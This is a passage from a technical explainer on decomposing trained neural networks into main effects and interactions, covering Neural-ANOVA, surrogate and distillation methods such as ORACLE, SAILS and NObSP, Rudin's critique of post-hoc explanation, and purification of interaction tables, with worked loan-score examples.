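With two inputs, training fits the mixed partial derivative of N:

g(x₁, x₂) = ∂²N/∂x₁∂x₂ ≈ f(x₁, x₂).

Suppose both inputs run from 0 to 1. Integrating g over x₂ undoes the differentiation in x₂, so the average of g at a fixed x₁ is

m₁(x₁) = ∂₁N(x₁, 1) − ∂₁N(x₁, 0),

where ∂₁ is the derivative with respect to x₁. Integrating over x₁ as well gives the overall mean, a signed sum over the corners of the square:

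g_∅ = N(1, 1) − N(1, 0) − N(0, 1) + N(0, 0).

The average m₂ has the same form with the inputs swapped. The components g₁, g₂ and g₁₂ then follow by subtraction, as in the general definition.

A continuous version of the loan table shows the calculation. Let income x₁ and debt x₂ each run from 0 to 1, and let the score be

f = 30 + 60x₁ − 40x₁x₂,

which equals the four scores of the table at the four corners. One function with this mixed derivative is

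N = 30x₁x₂ + 30x₁²x₂ − 10x₁²x₂².

The antiderivative is 50 at the corner (1, 1) and zero at the other three, so the constant is 50. Its derivative in x₁ is 30x₂ + 60x₁x₂ − 20x₁x₂², which equals 30 + 40x₁ at x₂ = 1 and zero at x₂ = 0. Subtracting the constant gives the main effect of income, 40x₁ − 20. In the same way, the main effect of debt is 10 − 20x₂, and the interaction is −40(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). At the four corners, these components equal those of the loan table.

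### Why the choice of antiderivative doesn't matter

Many different functions N have the same mixed derivative. When Lindell and colleagues trained a one-input network on definite integrals of a known function, it recovered the antiderivative only up to a constant. With two inputs, N can vary by much more than a constant, because adding any function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone leaves g unchanged. In the loan example, adding 1,000x₁³ to N changes nearly all its values but does not change g.

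The components don't depend on this choice. In the corner sum, an added function a(x₁) contributes a(1) − a(1) − a(0) + a(0) = 0. In m₁ it contributes a′(x₁) − a′(x₁) = 0, and in m₂ it disappears when we differentiate with respect to x₂.

The argument also works for K inputs. Two antiderivatives can then differ only by a sum of functions that each lack at least one input. If one of these functions lacks the input x_j, it vanishes when we compute m_S, because we either differentiate it in x_j or subtract its value at x_j = 0 from its equal value at x_j = 1.

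This cancellation is exact mathematically, but rounding makes it approximate on a computer. Training on g does not limit the size of the leftover functions. If they made N as large as a million, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round its values to the nearest sixteenth, and small components could be lost.

### The procedure for K inputs

For a general group S, the average of g is

m_S(x_S) = Σ_c (−1)^{z(c)} ∂_S N(x_S, c).

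Here ∂_S differentiates N once with respect to each input in S. The sum runs over every way c of setting the other inputs to 0 or 1, and z(c) counts the zeros. Limmer and colleagues compute the decomposition in five steps:

1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1.
2. Train N so that its mixed partial derivative in all K inputs matches the target values.
3. For each group S, differentiate N in the inputs of S and take the signed sum over the corners of the rest.
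4. Subtract the components of all smaller groups inside S.
5. Estimate the variance of each component numerically, for example by Monte Carlo.

Step 5 is necessary because a variance is the integral of a squared component, and N does not provide an antiderivative of the square. This integral has only one dimension for a main effect and two for a pair, so a fine grid could replace the random points. The component values themselves have no sampling error.

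One trained network provides the averages for every group S. Maître and Santos-Mateos (2022), in *Multi-variable Integration with a Neural Network*, fitted mixed derivatives in the same way for integrals in particle physics, but differentiated only in the inputs they integrated over, so each group S would need its own network.

### What the corner sums cost

The overall mean takes 2^K evaluations of N, one per corner. One value of a main effect takes half as many evaluations, each of a first derivative of N. Finding every component at a single point takes 3^K terms, because each input can be differentiated, set to 0 or set to 1. With two inputs, there are nine terms: four for the constant, two for each main effect and one for g itself.

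| Inputs | Overall mean | One value of a main effect | All components at one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 3.5 billion |

The corner sum is exact for g, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 11 inputs, it has 1,024 terms for one value of a main effect, about as many as the 1,000 background rows in the earlier Monte Carlo average, which had an error of about 3% of σ. With 20 inputs, it needs about 500 times as many evaluations as that average.

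Computing the derivatives also adds work. Low-order components need only low-order derivatives, but training needs the mixed derivative with respect to all K inputs at every data point and every step. For a single neuron, the chain rule gives this derivative one term for each way of dividing the inputs into groups, which makes two terms for two inputs, five for three, 15 for four and 115,975 for ten. Software shares much of this work between terms, but not all of it. Limmer and colleagues differentiated repeatedly with standard tools, which repeats some calculations, and found the speed and numerical stability satisfactory up to about ten inputs. They mention faster ways to compute high-order derivatives but did not use them.

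On a simulated piston with seven inputs, Neural-ANOVA took 857.6 seconds to train on average, compared with 121.3 seconds for an ordinary network. Both networks had 1,345 coefficients, so the extra time came from the derivatives, not from a larger model.

### Activation functions that survive differentiation

Rectified linear units, the most common activation function, don't work here. A network built from them is piecewise linear, so its mixed derivative in two different inputs is zero wherever it is defined. The model g would therefore be zero whatever the coefficients, and training could not change it. Maître and Santos-Mateos warn against these units for this reason, and Limmer and colleagues observed that they greatly reduced expressive power on the piston data.

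Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. Limmer and colleagues used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, for the simulated functions. For the smaller real datasets they used rectified polynomials, which are zero for negative inputs and a power of the input for positive ones. The power has to be high enough because, with one hidden layer and K inputs, K differentiations turn a power of K + 1 into an ordinary rectified linear unit and any power below K into zero.

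### The Ishigami shares

Limmer and colleagues first tested the method on the Ishigami function. The estimated shares were 0.305 for x₁ (exact value 0.314), 0.439 for x₂ (exact value 0.442) and 0.256 for the pair x₁x₃ (exact value 0.244). The shares of x₃ and of the other two pairs should be zero, and their estimates were all below 10⁻⁸.

The errors of about 0.01 probably come from step 5, not from the network. If the network fitted the function badly, the empty components would be unlikely to come out so close to zero. A Monte Carlo estimate of the pair's variance from about 2,000 random points would typically be off by 5%, which is the size of the error here. A fine grid would probably have given more accurate shares from the same trained network.

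They also used the function to simulate sensor failure. Industrial controllers sometimes have to decide in under a millisecond, which leaves little time to estimate a missing input. With x₂ and x₃ missing, the remaining components (the constant and the main effect of x₁) predicted the output with an error of 0.15, for outputs between 0 and 1. An ordinary network given the mean value of each missing input had an error of 0.25.

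The ordinary network did worse mainly because of x₂. At the mean of x₂, which is 0, the term 7 sin²x₂ has its minimum value of 0, but its average is 3.5. Any method that averages over x₂ would avoid this error, so the result supports averaging in general, not Neural-ANOVA specifically.

### Six datasets

The main comparison covers three simulated functions and three real datasets. The table lists the root-mean-square error on held-out data, again with outputs scaled from 0 to 1. The last column shows the error of a neural additive model, a sum of separate networks with one input each.

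| Data | Inputs | Rows | Ordinary network | Neural-ANOVA, all components | Up to pairs | Main effects only | Neural additive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ishigami | 3 | 10,000 | 0.00017 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.0506 | 0.0508 |
| Electronic circuit | 6 | 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00013 | 0.00011 | 0.0159 | 0.0161 |
| Piston | 7 | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00017 | 0.0162 | 0.0394 | 0.0386 |
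| Airfoil noise | 5 | 1,503 | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.167 | 0.123 |
| Power plant | 4 | 9,568 | 0.0533 | 0.0573 | 0.0577 | 0.0595 | 0.0568 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 1,030 | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.151 | 0.071 |

The Ishigami row seems to use the version of the function with 0.05 instead of 0.1. With 0.1, no additive model could have an error below about 0.064 on this scale, but two of them had errors of 0.051.

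Every full model fits the three simulated functions almost perfectly. The piston function needs high-order interactions. Its error falls from 0.0394 with main effects alone to 0.0162 when pairs are added, 0.0030 with triples and 0.00025 with groups of four. A plot of all main effects and pairs would leave out a small part of what the model computes.

The method does less well on real data. The full Neural-ANOVA model has about twice the error of an ordinary network on airfoil noise (0.090 against 0.044) and a higher error on concrete strength (0.103 against 0.074). The reported errors may also be slightly too low. For the airfoil and power plant data, Limmer and colleagues chose a smaller network with a penalty on large weights, and their averages leave out a few of these training runs that diverged.

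Limmer and colleagues connect the weaker results with small samples, which is plausible for concrete, with only about 620 training rows. Part of the reason may be that N has to be more complicated than the function it represents. With three inputs, f = x₁ requires N = ½x₁²x₂x₃, possibly plus terms that the mixed derivative removes, so x₂ and x₃ must appear in N in the right form even though they don't affect f. An ordinary network can ignore an input by giving it zero weights, but in a derivative network with one hidden layer, a neuron with a zero weight for any input contributes nothing to g.

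Keeping only the main effects of Neural-ANOVA gives almost the same error as a neural additive model on the simulated functions, but a higher error on every real dataset. On concrete, the error is more than double (0.151 against 0.071). Sample size can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears on the power plant data, which have almost as many rows as the simulations.

The reference distribution probably accounts for much of this. Truncation gives the best additive approximation over the distribution used for averaging, which here is uniform over the box, but the real data fill only part of that box. For example, a cubic metre of concrete can't contain the maximum amount of every ingredient. The corner sums give such impossible mixtures the same weight as real ones, whereas a neural additive model is fitted only to real ones.

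Limmer and colleagues also added noise to the piston training data. The derivative networks handled the noise about as well as ordinary networks, though their errors were slightly higher throughout.

### Which network the components describe

Neural-ANOVA decomposes the model g that it trains. It can't decompose an existing network, because no antiderivative of that network is available. A company that needs a certifiable model could deploy g itself, and the components would explain the deployed model with no surrogate error. The company would have to accept the loss of accuracy, which was considerable on the airfoil data.

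To explain an existing network with Neural-ANOVA, an analyst has to use that network's outputs as the training targets. Neural-ANOVA then becomes another surrogate, whose overall error limits the error of each component. Training conditions are better than with real data because the analyst can evaluate the network without noise at any number of points spread evenly over the box. The fits to the three simulated functions, which had the same advantages, were excellent, but those functions are smooth, whereas many trained networks have kinks or steep thresholds. Limmer and colleagues suggest copying a trained ordinary network as a possible fix for diverging runs, but they don't test this in their experiments.

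An analyst can also use the existing network to correct the averages. *Neural Control Variates with Automatic Integration* (2024) does this for general integrals by writing

average of f = average of g + average of (f − g).

Automatic integration gives the first term, and Monte Carlo estimates the second from evaluations of both models. The result has no systematic error even if g fits poorly. If the difference f − g has 1% of the variance of f, the sampling error is a tenth of that of plain Monte Carlo, so the same accuracy takes a hundredth of the evaluations. The same correction would work for m_S at a fixed x_S if g also fits well there.

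The uniform reference distribution affects both the variance shares and the truncation error. In the continuous loan example, the interaction accounts for a sixteenth of the variance, compared with a sixth in the original table, even though the scores at the corners are the same. The table contained only extreme applicants, while the uniform distribution also includes those in between, for whom the interaction is smaller.

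If the inputs are independent but not uniform, the analyst can replace each input with its rank, meaning the proportion of the population with a lower value. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 for any continuous input, so the corner sums then average over the real population. Ranks don't remove dependence between inputs, so income and debt would still need one of the methods for dependent inputs.

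### Integrals of trained networks in other fields

The particle physics experiments of Maître and Santos-Mateos give a better idea of training time and accuracy on a harder problem. They computed one integral over three variables and another over six, both of which also depended on physical parameters. The networks reached about three correct digits on the three-variable integral and took 0.02 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 0.8 for a conventional program. On the six-variable integral they reached about two digits and took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 50. Training took about ten hours per network, and they trained eight networks for each integral. By their estimate, the time saved exceeds the training time after about 360 million evaluations of the three-variable integral or 6 million of the six-variable one.

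They trained eight networks and used the spread of the eight answers as an error estimate. The estimate was usually about right, and only a small fraction of the integrals had much larger errors. The same check would suit Neural-ANOVA, because a component that changes from one training run to the next is unreliable. Accuracy was worst near the edges of the parameter range. In Neural-ANOVA, the inputs in S take the place of those parameters, so a main-effect curve may be less reliable at its ends than in its middle.

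Physicists still use this technique, and *Regionally Optimal Contour Deformations with Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks with the same kind of mixed derivative. Other recent work uses ordinary training on networks simple enough to integrate afterward. *Exact Integration of ReLU-type Neural Networks for Solving PDEs* (2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Each unit is zero on one side of a flat boundary and linear on the other, so the integral splits into integrals of simple functions over the regions where units are active. The difficulty is geometric because the program must first find those regions.

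A smoother version avoids the geometry. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, use one hidden layer with the softplus activation, log(1 + e^z), which looks like a rectified linear unit with a rounded kink. For a single neuron with z = w·x + b, the integral over one input x_j from 0 to 1 is

[A(z at x_j = 1) − A(z at x_j = 0)] / w_j,

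where A is the antiderivative of softplus. Integrating over a second input replaces A by its own antiderivative and divides by the next weight, and so on. These repeated antiderivatives belong to a known family of functions, the polylogarithms, which a computer can evaluate to about 15 digits. Ibata and colleagues tested them for up to ten inputs. For a network with 32 neurons that took two seconds to fit, the exact integrals agreed with conventional numerical integration to within 10⁻¹³.

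Ibata and colleagues' formula would provide every average that functional ANOVA needs, although they don't apply it to the decomposition. An analyst would hold the inputs in S fixed, add their contribution to b, and integrate over the rest. The network would train in the ordinary way, without high-order derivatives. It could also drop an irrelevant input by giving it zero weights, because the formula has a simple limit when a weight is exactly zero.

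The exact formula still involves 2^K corners, and small nonzero weights can make it inaccurate. Ten weights of 0.01 have a product of 10⁻²⁰, and dividing by that number magnifies rounding errors in the sixteenth digit until they are larger than the result itself. The formula also doesn't work for networks with a second hidden layer, so Ibata and colleagues return to numerical integration for those. To explain a deep network with the exact formula, an analyst must first find a shallow network that approximates it well enough.

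## Low-order surrogates fitted to a network's outputs

An analyst who wants only main effects and pairs can avoid the integrals altogether. The analyst runs the network on a large sample of inputs, records the outputs, and looks for the sum of one- and two-input functions

g(x) = g_∅ + Σ_j g_j(x_j) + Σ_{j<k} g_jk(x_j, x_k)

that comes closest to them in mean square. This is ordinary regression, with the network's outputs in place of measured data. The functions can be splines, tables, trees or small networks, and nobody has to average anything over the other 18 or 19 inputs.

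### What the regression finds

If the inputs are independent, the best possible fit is the truncated decomposition, because the dropped components, which sum to f_high, are orthogonal to every function of one or two inputs. In the loan table, the closest sum of an income effect and a debt effect gives the scores 40, 20, 80 and 60. These equal 50 ± 20 ± 10, with the same constant and main effects that the averages gave. Each score is wrong by 10 points, so the mean-square error is 100, which is the variance of the missing interaction.

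Regression can need far fewer network evaluations than direct averaging. With 20 inputs and 20 bins per input, a table-based surrogate has 68,971 coefficients. At ten evaluations per coefficient, fitting it takes about 690,000 evaluations, compared with 76 million for mapping the pairs by direct averaging. Solving for so many coefficients at once is a large computation, so practical methods use fewer bins or smoother functions.

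The regression also has a sampling error, because f_high acts like noise. With ten evaluations per coefficient, this error is roughly a tenth of the variance of f_high. It disappears if the network has no interactions above order two and the chosen functions can represent the remaining terms.

### Fitting where the applicants are

Dependent inputs change the result. Take the population in which 80% of high-income applicants have low debt and 80% of low-income applicants have high debt. The best additive fit is now the following:

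| Applicant | Share of population | Network's score | Additive fit | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, low debt | 10% | 30 | 46 | +16 |
| Low income, high debt | 40% | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| High income, low debt | 40% | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| High income, high debt | 10% | 50 | 66 | +16 |

The surrogate misses 8% of the variance, compared with 17% when all four kinds of applicant are equally common. But its error for the applicant with high income and high debt rises from 10 points to 16, because such applicants are now rare and least squares gives their errors less weight.

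With more than two inputs, the fitted main effects can also differ from those of the full decomposition. When the inputs were correlated and the function was x₂x₃, the best additive fit gave a small effect to x₁, although the function does not depend on x₁. Including pairwise interactions in the fit would remove this effect, but omitting a three-way interaction can cause similar errors in the pairwise terms.

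An analyst fitting a surrogate to a network can choose the population of inputs, unlike someone fitting a model to real outcomes. Shuffling each column of the data separately makes the inputs independent, and the regression then gives the truncated decomposition for that artificial population. However, part of the fit will describe the network's behaviour on input combinations that never occur.

### Students and teachers

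Machine learning researchers call this kind of imitation "distillation". A simple "student" model learns from the outputs of a complicated "teacher" model, which can label as many inputs as training requires.

Tan and colleagues (2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2023) compared distilled additive explanations with additive explanations based on partial dependence (the independent averages m_j), a global version of Shapley values, and gradients. The distilled explanations were generally the most accurate, which is close to inevitable, since they are fitted by least squares to make the sum as accurate as possible. Tree explanations, which can include interactions, tended to be more accurate still, but the machine learning practitioners in a user study were better able to use the additive ones.

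An auditor may have a system's risk scores but no access to the model that produced them. For this situation, Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou (2018) proposed *Distill-and-Compare*, which fits one transparent model to the scores and another of the same form to the actual outcomes, then compares their curves. One of their cases was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A statistical test suggested that the public COMPAS data lacked one or more inputs that the score uses, in which case no surrogate fitted to those data could fully account for the score.

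PRiSM (partial responses in structured models) decomposes a trained classifier before fitting a new one. In *How to Open a Black-Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023) first compute the trained classifier's one- and two-input components, either by averaging or from a fixed baseline. They then fit a penalised regression that selects and reweights these components to predict the actual outcomes. Users can deploy the resulting classifier instead of the original.

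PRiSM decomposes the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. This can remove interactions that the probability scale creates. Suppose the logit starts at −4 and each of two risk factors adds 2. The factors don't interact on the logit scale, but on the probability scale the first raises the risk from 2% to 12% and the second then raises it from 12% to 50%.

### Giving the main effects priority

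A pair function can express any main effect of its two inputs, so regression alone doesn't determine how to divide g between main effects and pair functions. In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) choose this division with a rule they call stacked orthogonality, which makes the main effects capture as much of the function's behaviour as possible. They fit a neural additive model with interactions and then orthogonalise its parts. Purification is a related operation that also moves lower-order effects out of interactions.

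The rule differs from hierarchical orthogonality when inputs are dependent. If main effects capture as much as they can, they form the best additive fit. So in the x₂x₃ example, x₁ keeps its small effect even though the surrogate includes a pair term that makes that effect unnecessary. Main effects fitted this way suit a reader who will look only at their plots, but not an auditor who wants to know which inputs the network uses.

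Kohler and colleagues applied the method to the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed and found the results plausible. But plausible curves are weak evidence that a surrogate matches the network, because a surrogate that smooths away the network's odd behaviour will usually look more plausible than the network itself.

### ORACLE's tables of bins

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, bring the regression close to Fisher's tables. Their method divides each input's range into L bins and fits a table of L values for every main effect and a table of L × L values for every pair. It has four steps:

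1. Replace each input value in the sample by its bin.
2. Fit all the tables together, by least squares, to the network's outputs.
3. Centre the tables so that every main effect averages to zero, as does every row and column of an interaction.
4. Rank the pairs by the root-mean-square value of their interaction tables.

If every input has two equally common values and the network has no interactions above order two, fitting a second-order surrogate to the network's outputs is the classical analysis of a factorial experiment and recovers the interactions exactly.

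Kim and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from five methods based on Shapley values. The table shows NDCG@5, a ranking score that reaches 1 when the five strongest pairs come first in the right order. The reference ranking comes from averages of the network's output for each pair.

| Data | Inputs | ORACLE | Shapley-based methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial factorial experiment | 5 | 1.000 | 0.869–1.000 |
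| Airfoil noise | 5 | 0.909 | 0.671–0.799 |
| kin8nm, a regression benchmark | 8 | 0.992 | 0.613–0.945 |
| Features from an image network | 8 | 0.719 | 0.824–0.926 |
| Features from a text network | 8 | 0.812 | 0.855–0.965 |

ORACLE does better in the first three rows, but even a random ranking would score fairly well because five inputs form only ten pairs. If the ten true strengths fell evenly from 10 to 1, random rankings would average 0.65. The confidence intervals are also wide. On the airfoil data, they run from 0.69 to 1.00 for ORACLE and from 0.59 to 1.00 for the best Shapley-based method.

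A method can rank effects correctly but still misestimate their strengths. On a measure of agreement between estimated and reference strengths, where 1 is perfect, ORACLE scored 0.64 on the artificial data, 0.37 on kin8nm and 0.14 on the airfoil data, though it outperformed the other five methods on all three. The 0.64 is surprising because recovery on the artificial data should in theory be exact. The two sets of strengths may be on different scales, or the network may not have learned the function exactly.

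For the image and text tests, Kim and colleagues compressed the internal features of two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and BERT, to eight numbers each. ORACLE ranked the pairs worse than every Shapley-based method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to complicated interactions that a constant value per bin represents badly. Better rankings might not have explained much, because the eight numbers are mixtures of features and have no obvious meaning.

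### A closer look at the airfoil results

A simpler version of ORACLE did better than the full one on the airfoil data, scoring 0.986 against 0.909. It calculates a separate table of averages for each pair instead of fitting a joint regression. This gives it a built-in advantage, because the reference strengths also come from pair averages. The joint regression moved the ranking away from this reference, but the scores don't establish which version describes the network better.

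The number of bins mattered about as much as the choice of version:

| Bins per input | Coefficients | NDCG@5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51 | 0.907 |
| 5 | 181 | 0.980 |
| 7 | 391 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 681 | 0.853 |

The dataset has 1,503 rows, so with nine bins there are only slightly more than two rows per coefficient, and many cells are nearly empty. Evaluating the network on more inputs would fill these cells, but some of those inputs would be unrealistic airfoils. The main experiment apparently used five bins too, since its plots label the lowest, middle and highest bins 0, 2 and 4, but it scored 0.909 rather than 0.980. If the settings were the same, scores can differ by 0.07 between runs, so neither the advantage of the simpler version nor the effect of the number of bins is well established.

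A more basic problem is that Kim and colleagues define the target interaction from conditional averages, which give pure interactions only when the inputs are independent. Their proof of orthogonality assumes that a centred function of one input has zero mean given another input, which is generally false when the inputs are dependent.

For example, if x₁ and x₂ are standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional remainder found earlier for the product x₁x₂ has a variance of 0.5, so the target strength is √0.5, or about 0.71. ORACLE's centring gives every cell of the grid the same weight. If each bin holds the same number of people, this amounts to averaging as if the inputs were independent, which makes the whole product an interaction with a strength of 1. More data and finer bins would therefore bring ORACLE's estimate closer to 1 rather than to the target of 0.71.

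The centring step in the printed algorithm is also flawed. It subtracts the row and column means from each interaction table but doesn't add them to the main effects. If a fit of the loan table put everything except the constant into the interaction, the printed procedure would lose both main effects and return 40, 60, 60 and 40 instead of 30, 30, 90 and 50. A fit whose tables are already centred loses nothing. On the airfoil data, a version without centring scored almost the same (0.908 against 0.909), so the error may have done little harm there.

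In the published variance table for the airfoil network, the component variances add up to 216% of the variance the surrogate explains. They would add up to 100% if the components were orthogonal, so many of the fitted effects must cancel each other. The table's residual of 26.3% also understates how much the surrogate misses, because it is a share of the inflated sum. As a share of the total variance in the table, the residual is 43.5%, so main effects and pairwise interactions reproduce little more than half of the variation in this network's outputs.

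### Fitting slopes instead of outputs

In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) find pairwise interactions by fitting only additive models to the network's slopes. In the continuous loan example, f = 30 + 60x₁ − 40x₁x₂, the slope with respect to income is 60 − 40x₂. Among applicants with the same income, the slope falls from 60 for those without debt to 20 for those with the most. Such variation shows an interaction with income, as in Choi and colleagues' screening method.

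The method picks one input and divides its range into intervals. For each person in an interval, it moves the chosen input from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge while holding the person's other inputs fixed, then divides the change in output by the interval's width to get a slope. A separate additive model for each interval then predicts these slopes from the other inputs. In the loan example, the debt term is 20 − 40x₂ in every interval. Adding this up over income and centring the result gives −40(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), the interaction found earlier.

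The fitted curves also show the type of interaction. If the curves are the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the chosen input. If they differ only in scale, the interaction is a product of two one-input functions, and a single curve can display its shape. A term such as sin(πx₁x₆) fits neither case and needs a separate curve for each interval.

Heiß and colleagues tested this on functions of nine inputs with known interactions, using 1,000 sample points and 30 repetitions. With independent inputs and no interactions above order two, the method identified every type correctly. When an input had a correlation of about 0.85 with the chosen one, its values differed so much between intervals that the product check was impossible. Higher-order interactions also disrupted the check, even for inputs not involved in them.

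Heiß and colleagues then examined a model that predicts electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, from the weather and the time, focusing on solar radiation. All six other inputs appeared to interact with it, with values as low as 10⁻²⁵⁰ on a scale that resembles statistical significance. These values don't have their usual meaning, because a trained model's outputs contain no random noise, so the researchers treat them as a rule of thumb. The plots were more informative, showing that low radiation in the daytime went with higher consumption, which fits the need for artificial light. High radiation combined with high temperature also raised consumption, as one would expect from cooling.

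On average, the additive models reproduced 96% of the variation in the slopes, measured on the data used to fit them. This is a more demanding check than plausibility, and the missing 4% may reflect higher-order interactions. The electricity model was an ensemble of decision trees, and none of the four trained models in the simulations was a neural network. SAILS needs only a model's outputs, so it should work on networks too, but this is untested.

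### Projecting the last hidden layer

All the methods so far treat the network as a black box. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, use its internal values, called activations. In most networks the final layer only takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. The method looks for the part of this sum that belongs to each input:

1. Run the network with input k at its observed values and all other inputs at their means, and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
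2. Run it again with input k at its mean and the others at their observed values.
3. Use the activations from step 2 to predict both the network's normal outputs and the activations from step 1, and keep what they fail to predict.
4. Fit the leftover outputs with the leftover activations. The resulting weights, applied to the activations from step 1, give a function g_k(x_k).

This calculation is an oblique projection. It attributes to input k only what the other inputs' activations cannot reproduce, which prevents the double counting that conditional averages cause. The remainder is whatever the functions g_k do not explain, and Caicedo and colleagues interpret it as interaction.

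The remainder can also contain effects that are not interactions. Suppose a linear network computes x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are always equal. The activations for x₂ reproduce everything that x₁ does, and vice versa, so the method estimates both functions as practically zero. It then counts the entire output as interaction, although the network has none. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the method recovers both effects correctly.

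The main test used data generated from |x₁| + x₂³ + e^{x₃} + sin(2x₄), with an irrelevant fifth input. On a score where 1 means perfect recovery of the individual functions, NObSP reached 0.989, compared with 0.966 and 0.922 for two established methods, KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients. Because the function is purely additive, the test does not show whether NObSP can separate main effects from interactions. It also omits a distilled additive model, which would be the natural competitor. The score measures distance from the function that generated the data, so it also includes the network's own errors.

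On nine real datasets, Caicedo and colleagues checked whether the inputs with the largest attributed effects were also those whose removal changed the prediction most. Integrated Gradients did better than NObSP on eight of them and tied on the ninth, a small dataset of iris flowers. On the German credit data, the correlation was 0.962 for Integrated Gradients and 0.764 for NObSP. An analyst might accept a lower correlation to get curves instead of single scores, but NObSP has no advantage over Integrated Gradients for ranking inputs.

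### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that explaining a black box with a surrogate is a mistake when decisions seriously affect people. She reasons that a surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. An imperfect surrogate gives some people a wrong explanation, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is right.

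Rudin also warns that a surrogate can predict well while using the inputs differently from the original model. Journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores with a simple model and concluded that the scores depend on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may depend on age in a nonlinear way that their model did not capture. Similarly, if a network computes x₁² and another input x₂ is close to x₁² in the data, a linear surrogate will attribute nearly all of the output to x₂. More flexible main effects make this error less likely, but omitting an interaction can still cause it.

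The usual reply is that an analyst can measure fidelity. The network always returns the same output for the same input, so any gap between it and the surrogate is the surrogate's error, and the analyst can test as many new inputs as needed. In the dependent loan population, sorting applicants by the size of this error would put the two rare groups with 16-point gaps at the top, and adding the interaction would correct the errors. This answers much of the complaint that nobody knows where the explanation fails.

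It addresses the second complaint only in part, because with correlated inputs a surrogate can have small gaps for every real applicant and still have the wrong main effects. If a surrogate wrongly attributes an effect of income to spending, the analyst has to change spending while holding income fixed and see that the network's score stays the same to detect the error. That requires access to the network, which outside auditors of COMPAS did not have, and inputs that are at least somewhat unrealistic.

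Whether a black-box network is needed depends on the data. In Limmer and colleagues' comparison, a neural additive model predicted the strength of concrete about as well as an ordinary network. A company with such data has little reason to deploy the ordinary network and then explain it. On the airfoil data, the additive model's error was nearly three times as large as the network's, so replacing the network with it would greatly reduce accuracy.

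An auditor usually has no such choice and has to describe the black box that a bank or court already uses. A surrogate with its errors reported may be the best description available. The person affected by a decision is better off if the institution takes Rudin's advice, because an interpretable model that makes the decision has no surrogate error.

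## Making the fitted components unique

An interpretable model has no surrogate error, but its plots can still mislead. Once a model contains functions of two inputs, many different sets of plots give exactly the same predictions. Take the product x₁x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. For any numbers a and b,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) + b·x₁ + a·x₂ − ab.

Setting a = b = ½ gives (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, the decomposition found earlier for uniform inputs. Other values give other plots:

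| Value of a and b | Pair function | Main effect of x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x₁x₂ | Flat |
| ½ | (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | Rises by ½ |
| 1 | (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) | Rises by 1 |
| −1 | (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) | Falls by 1 |

Shifting each main effect so that it averages zero doesn't make the components unique, because the slopes stay the same. One can add any curve h(x₁) to the main effect of x₁ and subtract it from the pair function without changing the predictions, so training for accuracy alone doesn't favor one version over another.

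Yes-or-no inputs have the same problem. If they are coded as 1 and 0, "x₁ AND x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ minus "x₁ OR x₂". Two models could therefore compute the same function while one displays an AND rule without main effects and the other displays two main effects and a negative OR rule. Lengerich and colleagues show that AND and OR have the same main effects when all four input combinations are equally common. The interactions of AND and OR have the same size and opposite signs, and depend only on whether the two inputs are equal.

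This ambiguity can affect research as well as explanations. Wright, Ziegler and König used simulated genetic data to test whether random forests detect interactions, and concluded that forests are bad at finding them. One of their simulations used x₁x₂ and another used x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the interaction is equally strong in both, but the main effects are three times as strong in the second. They reach the more optimistic conclusion that forests find an interaction more easily when its inputs also have strong main effects.

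### Purifying a table

Purification removes the ambiguity after training. It works on models whose components are tables, such as sums of trees. For a table of two inputs, the steps are:

1. Subtract from each row its weighted mean, and add that mean to the main effect of the row's input.
2. Do the same for each column.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

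If the model has larger interactions, the procedure starts with those and works down to the smaller ones. It adds to one component whatever it subtracts from another, so the predictions stay the same.

Suppose a surrogate for the loan network has put its whole output into the pair table: 30 and 30 for low income, 90 and 50 for high income. With equal weights, the row means are 30 and 70, and subtracting them leaves 0, 0, 20 and −20. The column means are now 10 and −10, and subtracting them leaves −10, 10, 10 and −10. This single pass recovers the interaction from the original decomposition.

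It takes longer when the inputs are dependent. In the dependent loan population from earlier, the four kinds of applicant have weights of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and the pair table changes as follows:

| Pair table after | Low income, low debt | Low income, high debt | High income, low debt | High income, high debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Rows | 0 | 0 | 8 | −32 |
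| Columns | −6.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | −25.6 |
| Rows again | −10.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | −21.8 |
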